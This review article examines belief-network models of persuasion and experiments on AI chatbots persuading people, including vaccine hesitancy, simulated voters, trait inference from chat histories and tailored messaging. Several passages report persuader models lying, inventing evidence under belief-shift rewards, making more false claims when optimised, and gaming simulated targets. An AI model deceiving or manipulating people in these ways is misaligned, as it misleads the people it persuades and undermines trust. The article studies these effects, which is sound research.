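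The calculation assumes that willingness rises by 0.3 when a campaign raises B by one point. But a survey shows only that, among parents with the same view of the vaccine's safety, those who score one point higher on B tend to score 0.3 higher on C. Trust in doctors could explain part of this. Parents who trust their doctor may believe her when she says that measles is dangerous, and may also vaccinate because she recommends it. A leaflet about measles won't make anyone trust their doctor more. If trust accounts for half of the link, raising B by one point raises willingness by only 0.15, so the leaflet's gain falls to 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 and the safety campaign becomes the better choice.

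| What lies behind the links | Gain from the safety campaign | Gain from the measles campaign | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each belief directly affects willingness | 0.07 | 0.09 | Measles |
| Half of the measles link reflects a shared cause | 0.07 | 0.045 | Safety |
| Half of each link reflects a shared cause | 0.035 | 0.045 | Measles |

If the safety link is entirely causal, the choice reverses when a shared cause accounts for more than about 22% of the measles link. All three rows of the table are consistent with the same survey answers, so asking more parents the same questions wouldn't show which row is correct. A question about trust in doctors would help if trust is the shared cause, but there could be other shared causes that nobody has thought of.

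None of this affects the accuracy of a model's predictions. A parent who thinks measles is dangerous is more likely to be willing to vaccinate, whatever the reason for the link, so her view of measles helps to predict her willingness. Powell and colleagues also set the direction of three arrows arbitrarily, because direction should make no real difference to how well the network predicts answers. So r = .825 is no evidence that those arrows point the right way, and their direction could matter a lot to someone planning a campaign.

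Weisman and Gibson acknowledge the problem. In their network, as in the 2023 model by Powell and colleagues, the link between distrust of medicine and faith in parents' own expertise had no clear direction, and they think an unmeasured common cause might explain it. They also note that some links may not be causal. For example, believing that COVID often causes lasting harm to children more or less means believing that it is a serious disease for children.

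### Why one survey can't reveal a belief history

Two mothers could give identical answers on all 14 scales for different reasons. One might always have preferred natural remedies, which led her to distrust doctors and then to fear vaccines. The other might have had no strong views until her baby ran a high fever after a vaccination. She then decided that vaccines were dangerous, lost faith in the doctor who had reassured her and only later turned to natural remedies. The network would represent both with the same arrows, from the general preference to the specific fear, which is roughly right for the first mother but reverses cause and effect for the second.

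Powell and colleagues found that their rule about general and specific beliefs made little difference to how well their networks fitted the data. The rule is compatible with the survey answers, but networks with some of the arrows reversed might have fitted them just as well. The rule also excludes the possibility that parents decide first and find reasons later. For example, a mother who has missed her child's vaccination appointment might come to think of measles as a mild illness because that makes her feel better about missing it.

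Some evidence suggests that opinions about one vaccine can affect opinions about others. *Attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines may have “spilled over” to other, unrelated vaccines* compares American surveys from before and after the pandemic began. Liberals became more positive about vaccines against flu, measles, HPV and chickenpox, and conservatives became more negative. In Weisman and Gibson's network, the arrows run only from general hesitancy about childhood vaccines to beliefs about COVID vaccines, but during the pandemic, opinions about COVID vaccines may have affected opinions about other vaccines.

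But politicians and news channels may also have changed people's views of all vaccines at once. Comparing surveys over time shows what changed, which a single survey can't, but it doesn't establish why. To learn how a particular mother came to her view, a researcher would need to follow her over the years or ask her, and she might misremember.

The survey networks are also limited as a guide to persuading individuals, because they describe differences between people. *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* (Cassario and Brandt, 2024) points out that such differences don't show how beliefs are connected within one person. Parents who trust doctors more may also fear measles more, yet a particular father's fear of measles might not change when his trust in doctors does. Powell and colleagues fitted one network to everyone, which allows parents' scores to differ but assumes that each link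 is equally strong for all of them. Using a language model to build a network from a single person's interview is meant to avoid this assumption.

### Whether a change in one belief spreads to others

Experimenters can avoid much of the uncertainty by changing one belief and measuring the others. Political scientists distinguish opinions that are merely correlated across people from opinions that change together, which they call dynamic constraint. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2020) tested for dynamic constraint and found very little.

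In their largest study, participants read either one of four published opinion pieces or none. The pieces criticised subsidies for the Amtrak railway, the tax code, government health care for veterans and Wall Street regulation, and shared the theme that government wastes money and interferes with markets. Everyone then answered four questions on each subject. Someone who had just read about failings in veterans' health care might be expected to lose some faith in government spending on railways too.

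The researchers ran the experiment with 3,001 people from Mechanical Turk, 2,524 from another survey panel, and 2,181 congressional staff, journalists and other professionals. The articles clearly changed opinions on their own subjects, with 39 of 48 effects statistically significant. On the other subjects, only 9 of 144 effects were significant, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Averaged over the three groups, the change in other opinions was 1.4% as large as the change in the opinion the article addressed, with a 95% confidence interval from −8% to 6%.

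This seems to rule out any substantial spread, but there may have been little to find. Among the general public, opinions on the different subjects were almost unrelated, with average correlations of 0.06 on Mechanical Turk and 0.00 on the other panel, so a belief network would have predicted hardly any spread. The professionals are a better test because their opinions correlated at 0.22. If that correlation came entirely from one opinion directly causing another, roughly 22% of a change should pass from one subject to another. The experiment measured 6.4%, but the confidence interval runs from −25.7% to 26.2%, so it can't rule out 22%.

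Coppock and Green therefore also tested more closely connected opinions. They asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For half of them, the question specified employers "who have deeply held religious convictions", which raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. Participants then answered questions on same-sex marriage and school prayer, which correlated with the first question and with each other at 0.3 to 0.7. The two groups barely differed in their answers to these later questions. In a repeat with about 2,950 people, the only clear difference was the opposite of what was expected, as people who saw the religious wording were slightly less willing to excuse officials who object to issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples.

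However, this experiment may not have changed anyone's mind, in which case there was no change of opinion to spread. The extra words made the question about a different group of employers, and a person could easily think that only religious employers should have an exemption.

The third test, which repeated an earlier experiment, is more convincing. Participants saw the same figures on American income inequality drawn either on a full scale, which made the rise look small, or on a narrow one, which made it look steep. The steep graph increased the share who believed that inequality had risen, by 26 percentage points in the original experiment and 23 in the repeat. It had no statistically clear effect on whether people thought the economic system was fair. Both estimates were in the expected direction, at 0.18 and 0.07 standard deviations, so a small effect is possible, but it would be very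 small compared with the change in belief. Perhaps many participants didn't think that rising inequality made the system unfair.

People can connect their opinions when someone points out a conflict between them. Some participants said they wanted smaller government but more spending on education. Coppock and Green told half of them that these answers seemed inconsistent, then asked them all about five other areas of spending. On a scale from −1 (cut everything) to +1 (increase everything), those told of the inconsistency wanted less spending than the others, by 0.17 in the first survey and 0.15 in the repeat. Coppock and Green suggest that politicians hold consistent opinions because critics keep reminding them to. A persuader may therefore need to spell out what a belief implies for the decision, as well as change the belief.

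Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, reached a more favourable conclusion in two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each. They first surveyed the participants, estimated a network from the answers, and publicly registered their predictions of which other attitudes would change, and by how much, if one attitude changed. They later randomly assigned participants to a control group or to material that changed their attitude to terrorism, crime or banking. Other attitudes changed too, and those closer to the targeted attitude in the network typically changed more.

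The results may differ partly because of how closely related the subjects were. The four opinion pieces shared only an abstract theme, and an average across distantly related subjects could hide some spread from one subject to a closely related one. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt also used their participants' own views to measure how closely subjects were related. A political theorist may see inequality and fairness as closely related, but most people may not.

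It is also possible that nothing spread in either case, because material about crime might directly change someone's view of the police, whether or not it changes their attitude to crime. Coppock and Green make the general point that if a message in an experiment changes several opinions, researchers can't be sure that one change led to another. If it changes only one, that is good evidence that the change didn't spread. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt found that changes in the other attitudes generally went along with changes in the targeted one. But people who read the material carefully would probably change more in both, so this doesn't settle whether the change spread.

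Other experiments that Coppock and Green review mostly found narrow effects. Contact with immigrants reduced negative stereotypes without changing people's views on immigration policy, and raising trust in government didn't increase support for redistribution. In the exception, canvassers who talked to voters on their doorsteps about transgender rights also changed the voters' opinions on gay rights, a closely related issue.

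These findings support using messages about beliefs closely tied to the decision. The 2023 vaccination studies fit this pattern. They succeeded with messages about the danger of vaccines and the severity of disease, both of which were directly linked to the intention to vaccinate in the 2018 network. There is much less evidence that changing a parent's general worldview will change her view of vaccines.

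### Central and conflicting beliefs

A persuader might also use a network to judge which beliefs will be hard to change. In theory, a central belief, meaning one with many strong links, should resist persuasion because changing it would create conflict with the beliefs linked to it. *Inter‐attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes* (Brandt and Vallabha, 2023) tested this in one experiment with 890 American conservatives and two with about 1,300 liberals each. The experiments used moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of values the audience already holds. This changed opinions in 9 of 12 attempts, but central attitudes were no harder to change than peripheral ones, however the network was measured.

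This doesn't fit easily with the findings of Cassario and Brandt, who estimated a separate network for each participant in four studies. In the two studies that followed people over time, with 598 and 1,156 participants, attitudes that were more central in a person's own network were more stable. Cassario and Brandt suggest that Brandt and Vallabha may have missed the most central part of people's belief systems by asking only about political issues, not identities such as being a Republican. In Cassario and Brandt's own data, identities were more central than opinions on policy.

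The two studies also measured different things. An attitude can stay the same for months because nobody challenges it, and still change when someone makes a good argument. Moral reframing might also be unusually good at changing central attitudes, since it asks people to apply their values rather than give them up. At present, a persuader has little reason to avoid a belief just because it has many links.

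Conflict between a person's beliefs might better predict whether they will change their mind. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people find inconsistency uncomfortable and adjust their beliefs to reduce it. In *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs*, Dalege and van der Does (2022) calculated a score for this inconsistency for each person. They measured 20 beliefs about childhood vaccines or genetically modified food, including beliefs about what doctors, friends and others think, on a scale from −1 to 1. For each pair of linked beliefs, they multiplied the strength of the link by the gap between the person's two answers, then added up the results.

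Suppose a man is fairly sure that doctors consider vaccines safe (0.8) but doubts that vaccines benefit children (−0.4). The gap is 1.2. If the link between the two beliefs has a strength of 0.3, the pair adds 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 to his dissonance. With a link of 0.02, near the weakest that the researchers found, the same gap adds only 0.024.

The study followed 979 Americans who had some doubts about the safety of vaccines or modified food. During the second of three surveys, most participants read a message about the scientific evidence for safety, while a control group read nothing. People with more dissonance beforehand changed their beliefs more during that survey (r = 0.24), and dissonance afterwards was a weaker predictor of change over the next ten days or so (r = 0.13). Accounting for the strength of the links slightly improved the correlation with change during the second survey, which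 was 0.22 with link strengths and 0.16 when all links were treated as equal.

Even the highest of these figures accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how much people changed. More importantly, it doesn't measure the direction of the change. About 38% of participants became more sceptical on average. Among those who already had a negative view, people with higher dissonance tended to move further towards scepticism, although only 43 people in the vaccine group started with a negative view. People seem to have resolved their conflicts in favour of what they already believed, so a campaign that targeted the most conflicted parents could make some of them more opposed to vaccines.

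Dissonance also predicted average change about as well in the control group as among people who had read a message, so it may indicate whose answers are likely to change anyway rather than who is open to persuasion. Carelessness could be part of the explanation, since someone who ticks boxes at random will give conflicting answers and will give different ones next time. Dalege and van der Does propose a more direct test, in which researchers would measure a person's dissonance and then send a message about the belief with the most conflict. They expect this message to change the person's belief more than a message about a belief with little conflict would, but a campaign would also need to know which way the belief was likely to move.

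## Language-model simulations of individual believers

To know what would change a particular father's mind, a persuader needs a model of his beliefs rather than those of parents in general. The father could draw this model himself. In *Belief Miner* (Salim, Hoque and Mueller, 2024), 94 online workers, and later another 101, drew small networks of the causes and effects of climate change, but they had to choose from factors the researchers supplied. A language model can instead interview the father and ask about whatever he brings up.

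### Building a network from an interview

*HugAgent* uses a chatbot to interview people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, and builds a network of each person's beliefs from the answers. The network starts with only the person's overall stance, such as support for cameras. If an answer contains a new concept, the software lists it as a candidate, and adds it to the network once the person has mentioned it often or confidently enough. When the network has at least three important concepts, the chatbot starts asking how they connect, for instance whether privacy raises or lowers the person's support for cameras, and how strongly.

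Here, the network chooses the next question. When the researchers tested how well language models could predict a person's other answers, they gave the models the interview transcript, not the diagram. The results therefore measure how much a model can learn from an interview and don't directly test whether the diagram is right.

The researchers kept 54 of more than 120 participants after quality checks. In one task, a model had to work out whether a person thought that some factor, such as more reliable technology, would increase or reduce support for cameras. Most models were right 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. The 13 participants in the repeat test matched their own earlier answers 84.8% of the time.

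The other task, predicting how participants said their opinion would change under new conditions, is closer to what a persuader wants to know. The conditions might be, say, that the police kept footage for only two days and checked it only after a problem. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two points on a ten-point scale, or one point on a five-point scale. The best model scored 68.6%, while people repeating their own answers scored 85.7%. Several models scored about 58%, no better than always giving the most common answer, although that rule was much worse at predicting the size and direction of changes.

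The models' main mistake was failing to notice that a person's view had changed. On healthcare, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly judged whether a view had changed only 49% of the time, but it got the direction of change right 89% of the time. Longer interviews seemed to improve predictions of current beliefs but made almost no difference to predictions of change. In a test on the camera questions, removing the first seven answers worsened predictions the most, so people may give their decisive reasons early.

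The researchers also swapped the transcripts, with these results for GPT-4o:

| What the model received | Current beliefs | Changes in belief |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| The person's own interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| Someone else's interview on the same topic | 54.5% | 39.3% |
| Background details only | 58.5% | 39.8% |

Giving the model a stranger's interview worked no better than giving it the person's age, education and other background details, so the model must have been using what was particular to each person. But very little of this benefit carried over to a new topic. A campaign that wanted to predict Tom's reaction to a change in the camera scheme would have to interview him about cameras, because an interview about healthcare would add only about five points over his background details alone. Newer models may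 do better than those tested. HugAgent's ethics statement forbids using it to persuade or target anyone.

### Other ways to simulate a person

Some researchers collect far more information about each person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 people using two-hour interviews, and according to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), the simulations reproduced the participants' answers with 85% accuracy. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reported much weaker results for simulations based on each person's answers to more than 500 questions. It tested them on 164 outcomes from 19 studies, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms. The simulations' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real person's, and were only modestly more accurate than those of a language model that knew nothing about the person.

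The two results use different measures, which may explain part of the gap. If 85% of people would refuse to share a false story, a model that always predicts a refusal is right 85% of the time but can't identify anyone who would share it. Correlation measures whether the model picks up such differences between people, and a persuader who wants to treat Anna and Tom differently needs a model that does this.

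Thinner profiles do poorly too. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, gave 12 models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 people from an earlier experiment. Those people had rated a statement about immigration or fuel, seen other people's ratings, and had a chance to change their own. The best correlation between a model's first ratings and the real ones was 0.31, and the models were even worse at predicting who would change their rating. For 11 of the 12 models, the simulated people also followed others' opinions more closely than the real people had. HugAgent's models made the opposite error, predicting too little change, so no simple correction would fix both.

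Adding beliefs to a profile can help, even if they are not the person's own. In *BELIEFSIM*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether individual Americans would accept particular claims as true. They gave language models two kinds of information about beliefs: the person's own verdict on two other claims, and imputed beliefs, which the researchers filled in from the most common World Values Survey answers of a demographic group, such as women or people over 60.

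The imputed beliefs gave better predictions than either the person's own verdicts or the two combined. With imputed beliefs and demographic details, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 65.6% on a set of rumours and from 88.9% to 90.9% on a standard test of misinformation. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever type of belief worked best. On the standard test, the models were nearly as accurate without any information about the person, so most of the accuracy came from the claim itself.

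Borah and colleagues gave the models only two verdicts from each person, on unrelated rumours, and none of the person's reasons. This reveals very little about anyone, so the results don't show that group data are more useful than knowing the individual. After further training that kept the group beliefs separate from individual verdicts, one model reached 92.4% on a new group of participants, although the items in that test may have been easier to predict.

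Borah and colleagues also checked for stereotyping. They took claims that two demographic groups, such as rural and urban people, had judged alike, and switched a person's label from one group to the other. Some models often changed their prediction. A campaign that relied on such a model would tailor its messages to differences that don't exist.

### Inferring traits from chats and posts

Most campaigns can't interview their targets, but they may be able to read what they have written. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o guess whether users of two websites leaned Republican or Democratic. They scored its guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.5. From posts on non-political subjects, GPT-4o scored 0.685 for users of Debate.org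 and 0.799 for users of Reddit. With political posts, the scores rose only to 0.750 and 0.829.

The model's score on single texts rose with its confidence, from about 0.5 when it was least confident to above 0.8 when it was most confident. A campaign could therefore contact only the people whose politics seemed clearest. But the Reddit users had written comments that were well received in a conservative or a Democratic forum. Voters with weaker or mixed loyalties are probably harder to classify.

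Chatbot histories are more private and much longer. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age or religion, and had a language model guess such facts from the rest. It scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It failed to identify half of the women as women, often because they had asked technical questions, and it placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group.

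Political choices were harder to infer. Among 212 Indian participants, the model scored 0.71 for religion but only 0.52 for how they had voted, though the voting score was still higher than its score from their search or YouTube histories. This may be partly because people seldom discuss politics with a chatbot. Before filtering, about a third of all messages contained personal information, but only 1.5% of those, or roughly one in 200 of all messages, revealed political views.

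Results for personality are also modest. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* cites a system that inferred traits from job interviews with an average correlation of 0.37, which accounts for about 14% of the variation between people. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three models on 555 interviews and concluded that the models' ability to infer personality was still limited.

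All of these scores are for labels such as party or age group, which say little about a person's reasons.

### Following belief through a conversation

Most studies measure belief only before and after a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) also had participants rate their belief from 0 to 100 after every message from the persuader. They used their research platform, PersuasionTrace, to record 255 conversations, each with a different American participant. OpenAI's GPT-5 argued against the participant's initial position, usually over four turns, and its instructions allowed it to lie.

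GPT-5 changed people's ratings in conversations about a set topic, conversations about a decision in their own lives, and spoken conversations about a topic. Each change was significantly larger than in a control group that talked about something unrelated, though that group had only nine people.

Moore and colleagues used a clustering program to group 84 people who had discussed whether social media make people stupid by how their ratings had moved. The 44 people in one group barely changed their ratings. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on, then went partly back and settled. On average, they finished about eleven times as far from their starting point as the first group did (0.437 against 0.039 on the study's scale). A survey taken only at the end would not have shown the partial return.

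The two groups may not be natural types of people. The researchers set the program to find two groups, so it would have split any sample in two, and they note that the split mostly reflects how much people moved overall. Answering the same question after every message could also have made people more careful to stay consistent.

### Simulating the person being persuaded

Moore and colleagues then built a simulated target with an explicit belief network. Unlike HugAgent's networks, these don't come from interviews. For each of 27 debate topics, one language model proposed four related beliefs and the arrows between them, and another estimated how likely each combination of beliefs was. When the simulated target receives a message, the system goes through three steps:

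1. A language model breaks the message into separate claims, and notes which belief each one concerns, how strongly it supports the persuader's side, and whether it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.
2. The network updates the beliefs by a fixed rule.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

The rule in the second step works with odds. For a claim that supports a belief,

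new odds = old odds × (1 + *f* × *u*)

Here *u* is the strength of the support, from 0 to 1. The force *f* depends on how relevant the claim is and how much this simulated person responds to that style of argument. For a claim that counts against the belief, the system divides by the same factor instead.

Suppose a simulated Tom gives a 40% chance that cameras cut crime, so his odds are 0.67. He reads about solved burglaries, with *f* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.8. The factor is 1.4, which raises the odds to 0.93 and the probability to about 48%. If the chance that he supports the scheme is 70% when he thinks cameras work and 30% when he doesn't, his overall support rises from 46% to about 49%. (These numbers are invented.)

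Moore and colleagues compared this network with two language models playing the target. One had no network, and the other had the network described in its instructions but no updating rule. The last column of the table compares GPT-5 as a persuader with a script that only repeated that the statement was true or false. A positive number means the script moved the target more than GPT-5's arguments did.

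| Target | Human-likeness (0–100) | Error in predicting specific people | Extra movement from bare repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief network | 81.3 | 0.1429 | −0.069 |
| Language model with the network in its instructions | 64.2 | 0.1450 | +0.098 |
| Plain language model | 64.7 | 0.1454 | +0.076 |
| Real people | 80.0 | 0.1507 | no data |

The human-likeness scores come from another language model, GPT-5.4, which rated 50 conversations of each kind. It gave real people only 80 out of 100, and the difference between them and the network was not statistically significant. The scores measure how closely each conversation matched GPT-5.4's standard for a human one, which may be wrong. They suggest that the updating rule matters, because describing the network to a language model didn't raise that model's score.

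The error column is more relevant to individual prediction. The researchers started each simulation with the beliefs a real participant had reported before the conversation, ran it three times, and compared the final beliefs with human results. As a benchmark, they predicted each person's beliefs from those of other participants with similar starting beliefs. All three simulations did slightly better than this benchmark. The network produces much more convincing conversations than the plain language model, but its error was only 0.0025 lower. The test covered one topic and 84 people, and Moore and colleagues call it a pilot.

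### Testing messages on simulated voters

Simulated targets might still be useful to campaigns if they react to messages as voters do on average. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) recreated a well-known Facebook experiment on getting people to vote. As in the real experiment, messages that showed what friends were doing worked better than plain information, but the simulated effects were about ten times too large. A campaign could have used the simulation to choose between the two messages, but not to decide whether either was worth paying for.

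The choice of simulator can even affect which message looks most persuasive. Moore and colleagues ranked five leading language models and the repetitive script by how much each persuaded the simulated targets. The script ranked second of six against the plain language model, first against the one with the network in its instructions, and last against the network itself. In one conversation about internet censorship, the script moved the plain language model's belief from 0.03 to 0.92 while GPT-5's arguments had almost no effect, which is not how anyone would expect a voter to react.

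### Training a persuader on a simulated target

These errors matter more when developers use a simulated target to train a persuader. *ToMAP* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning, in which software tries many replies and learns to produce more of those that earn a high reward. The reward is the change in the simulated target's attitude. If repetition shifts that attitude, the persuader will learn to repeat itself, and its score will rise without it getting better at persuading people.

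*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trains a persuader with a reward based on changes in the simulated target's internal state after every turn. The persuader also worked on models not used in training, so it hadn't just learned the quirks of one model. But models can share quirks, such as the excessive conformity of 11 of the 12 models in the study by Proma and colleagues, so only a test on people can establish that a persuader has learned something about people.

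Training can also reward dishonesty. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training in which one language model played the prosecutor in criminal cases from London's Old Bailey and another played a juror. The prosecutor was supposed to use only the evidence in the file. When the reward depended only on how far the juror's belief shifted, the prosecutor invented evidence more often. Training with real jurors might have the same effect, since a juror who couldn't check the file might believe the invented evidence too.

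A simulated target can also be too hard to persuade. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared human targets with a bot that responded rationally to information. Messages from OpenAI's o3 model and from human persuaders succeeded with people far more often than they would have with the bot. With people, neither o3 nor the human persuaders often asked what the target knew or wanted, and o3 mostly just supplied information. A persuader trained on the rational bot would have learned to find out what information its target lacked, which was mostly unnecessary with these people.

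## Experiments comparing tailored with untailored messages

Interviews, profiles and simulated voters are worth paying for only if a message tailored to one person persuades that person better than a good message for everybody. The first experiments with language models had conflicting results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT match messages to people's psychological profiles. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages were significantly more influential than unmatched ones. In the same year, Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details and found no significant advantage. Tappin's team had earlier found a gain of about 70% using video ads it had already tested on people, but only for ads on a single issue that were matched to viewers on one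 trait.

All of these experiments tested single messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* raised the possibility that tailoring would help more in a conversation.

### The largest experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this on 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants in the conversation groups rated and explained their opinion on one issue, talked for about nine minutes on average with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their opinion again.

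In the first of the three studies, the researchers gave some models the person's rating and written explanation before the conversation began. If Tom had talked to one of these models, it would have had the information that he thinks cameras cost too much and do nothing about crime. No other large experiment has come closer to targeting people by their reasons. For the second study, the researchers also trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the person's rating, explanation and nine other details, such as age, party and trust in AI. In the second and third studies, they gave the same information to the software that chose among the model's candidate replies.

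Averaged over all these methods, personal information made a conversation 0.43 points more persuasive on the 0–100 scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Conversations without it moved people by 8.5 points, so the information made the models about 5% more persuasive. No method added more than a point in any study.

People's reasons may still be useful to a persuader. Tom would probably repeat his objections in his first reply, so the experiment measured only the effect of giving them to the model a few minutes earlier. The same information might improve a leaflet more, because its reader can't reply, but Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of personal information only in conversations.

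Another part of the experiment also suggests that attention to the individual matters less than one might expect. The researchers told the models to use one of several strategies, including moral reframing and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out a person's views before offering any arguments. Models told to use either of these were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. Perhaps the models carried out these strategies badly, or used turns on them that they would otherwise have filled with facts.

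### What helped more than tailoring

Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effects of several other methods of making a model more persuasive. The last column shows how much people's views shifted, compared with the control group, when the method was not used.

| Change | Gain in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information about the target | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, with openly available models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
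| The same software, with models that companies had already refined | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o in place of a 200-word message | 2.94 | 6.1 |
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 in place of a 200-word message | 3.60 | 6.9 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model (projected) | 1.59 | 10.6 |

Tailoring had the smallest effect, though sometimes by only a small margin. Picking the best of many replies made the companies' own models only 0.63 points more persuasive, which, given the uncertainty, is not clearly more than the gain from tailoring. The larger gains from training came with cruder models, or from whatever training the companies had done themselves. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size.

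The number of factual claims a model made seems to explain much of the difference between conditions. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. By that estimate, knowing a person's reasons, age and party adds about as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims. The comparison is rough because the instructions may have changed more about the conversations than the number of claims.

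The more persuasive models also made more inaccurate claims. The researchers checked 466,769 claims using a version of GPT-4o with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. Using software to pick the most persuasive reply also lowered accuracy, by about two percentage points in the openly available models.

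The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to supply 25 facts in nine minutes makes false claims because it runs out of accurate ones.

In the conversations that the researchers identified as likely to be the most persuasive, people moved by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained about 22 claims each, 30% of which were inaccurate. In the average condition, people moved by 9.4 points, and conversations contained fewer than six claims, 16% of which were inaccurate. A campaign that wants the largest possible effect therefore has more reason to worry about the accuracy of its chatbot's claims than about how much the chatbot knows about each person.

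### What the 81.2% figure compares

People often cite a much smaller experiment as proof that tailoring works. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. The researchers assigned sides at random, so some participants had to defend a view they didn't hold. In half of the conditions, the researchers gave the opponent the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

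People who debated GPT-4 when it had this information had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without it (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Leaving out ties, this is equivalent to GPT-4 being more persuasive than the human opponents 64.4% of the time, which is not the share of people whose minds it changed.

The comparison changes the persuader and the information at once, so some of the advantage may belong to GPT-4 itself. To isolate the tailoring effect, one has to compare GPT-4 with and without the information:

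| Opponent | Odds of closer agreement, relative to a human without information | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without information | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, so the information raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) later found a calculation error and replaced the result in an *Author Correction* in September 2026. The correct P value is 0.07, and the interval for the increase runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now write that this comparison alone can't establish an advantage for personalisation.

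So the experiment is compatible with both no tailoring effect and a very large one. It is also consistent with the UK result. If ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of about 25 points, a shift of 0.43 points raises the odds by roughly 3%, which is inside the interval.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), from October, repeats the mistake about what was compared, even though it had already been corrected. It describes the 81.2% as an advantage over a persuader without personal data, and cites it as part of a consensus that personalisation is decisive. In the paper's own experiment, all four AI conditions used personalised messages and only the control group received a neutral text, so the design can compare the four models but can't show what personalisation contributed. The supposed consensus also rests on little evidence. *A Meta-Analysis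 of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

### Policy messages and donation appeals

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* compares GPT-4's tailored messages with its generic ones, a comparison the 81.2% figure doesn't provide. In May 2024, GPT-4 argued against the views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on what teachers may say about politics in class. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their traits and beliefs. Two more groups had six-turn conversations with GPT-4, which argued directly with one group and used motivational interviewing with the other, encouraging people to find their own reasons to change.

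The researchers had predicted that the generic message would persuade people least, the tailored message slightly more, and the conversations most. All four approaches changed people's attitudes, by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, but none was clearly better than the generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points, so they are good evidence against a big tailoring effect but could easily have missed one of 0.43 points.

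In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg measured donations instead of stated beliefs. Each participant saw six short posts from cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some matched the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were deliberately mismatched. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might see an appeal written for young, left-wing, non-religious women.

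In the first study, with 658 people, correctly tailored appeals raised no more money than generic ones, while wrongly tailored appeals reduced donations. In the second, with 642 people, each correctly tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a wrongly tailored one. The difference between correctly tailored and generic posts was statistically significant but amounted to about a quarter of a cent.

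The reason the studies differ is unclear. Both used the same GPT-4.5 posts, but the human posts were new, and the tailored ones were written by people for others like themselves, which may have made them better. But the tailoring effect didn't differ significantly between human and AI posts, so chance is an equally good explanation. All six charities also competed for the same ten cents. A tailored post could therefore do well by drawing donations away from the post below it, which would do little for a charity that wants people to give more overall.

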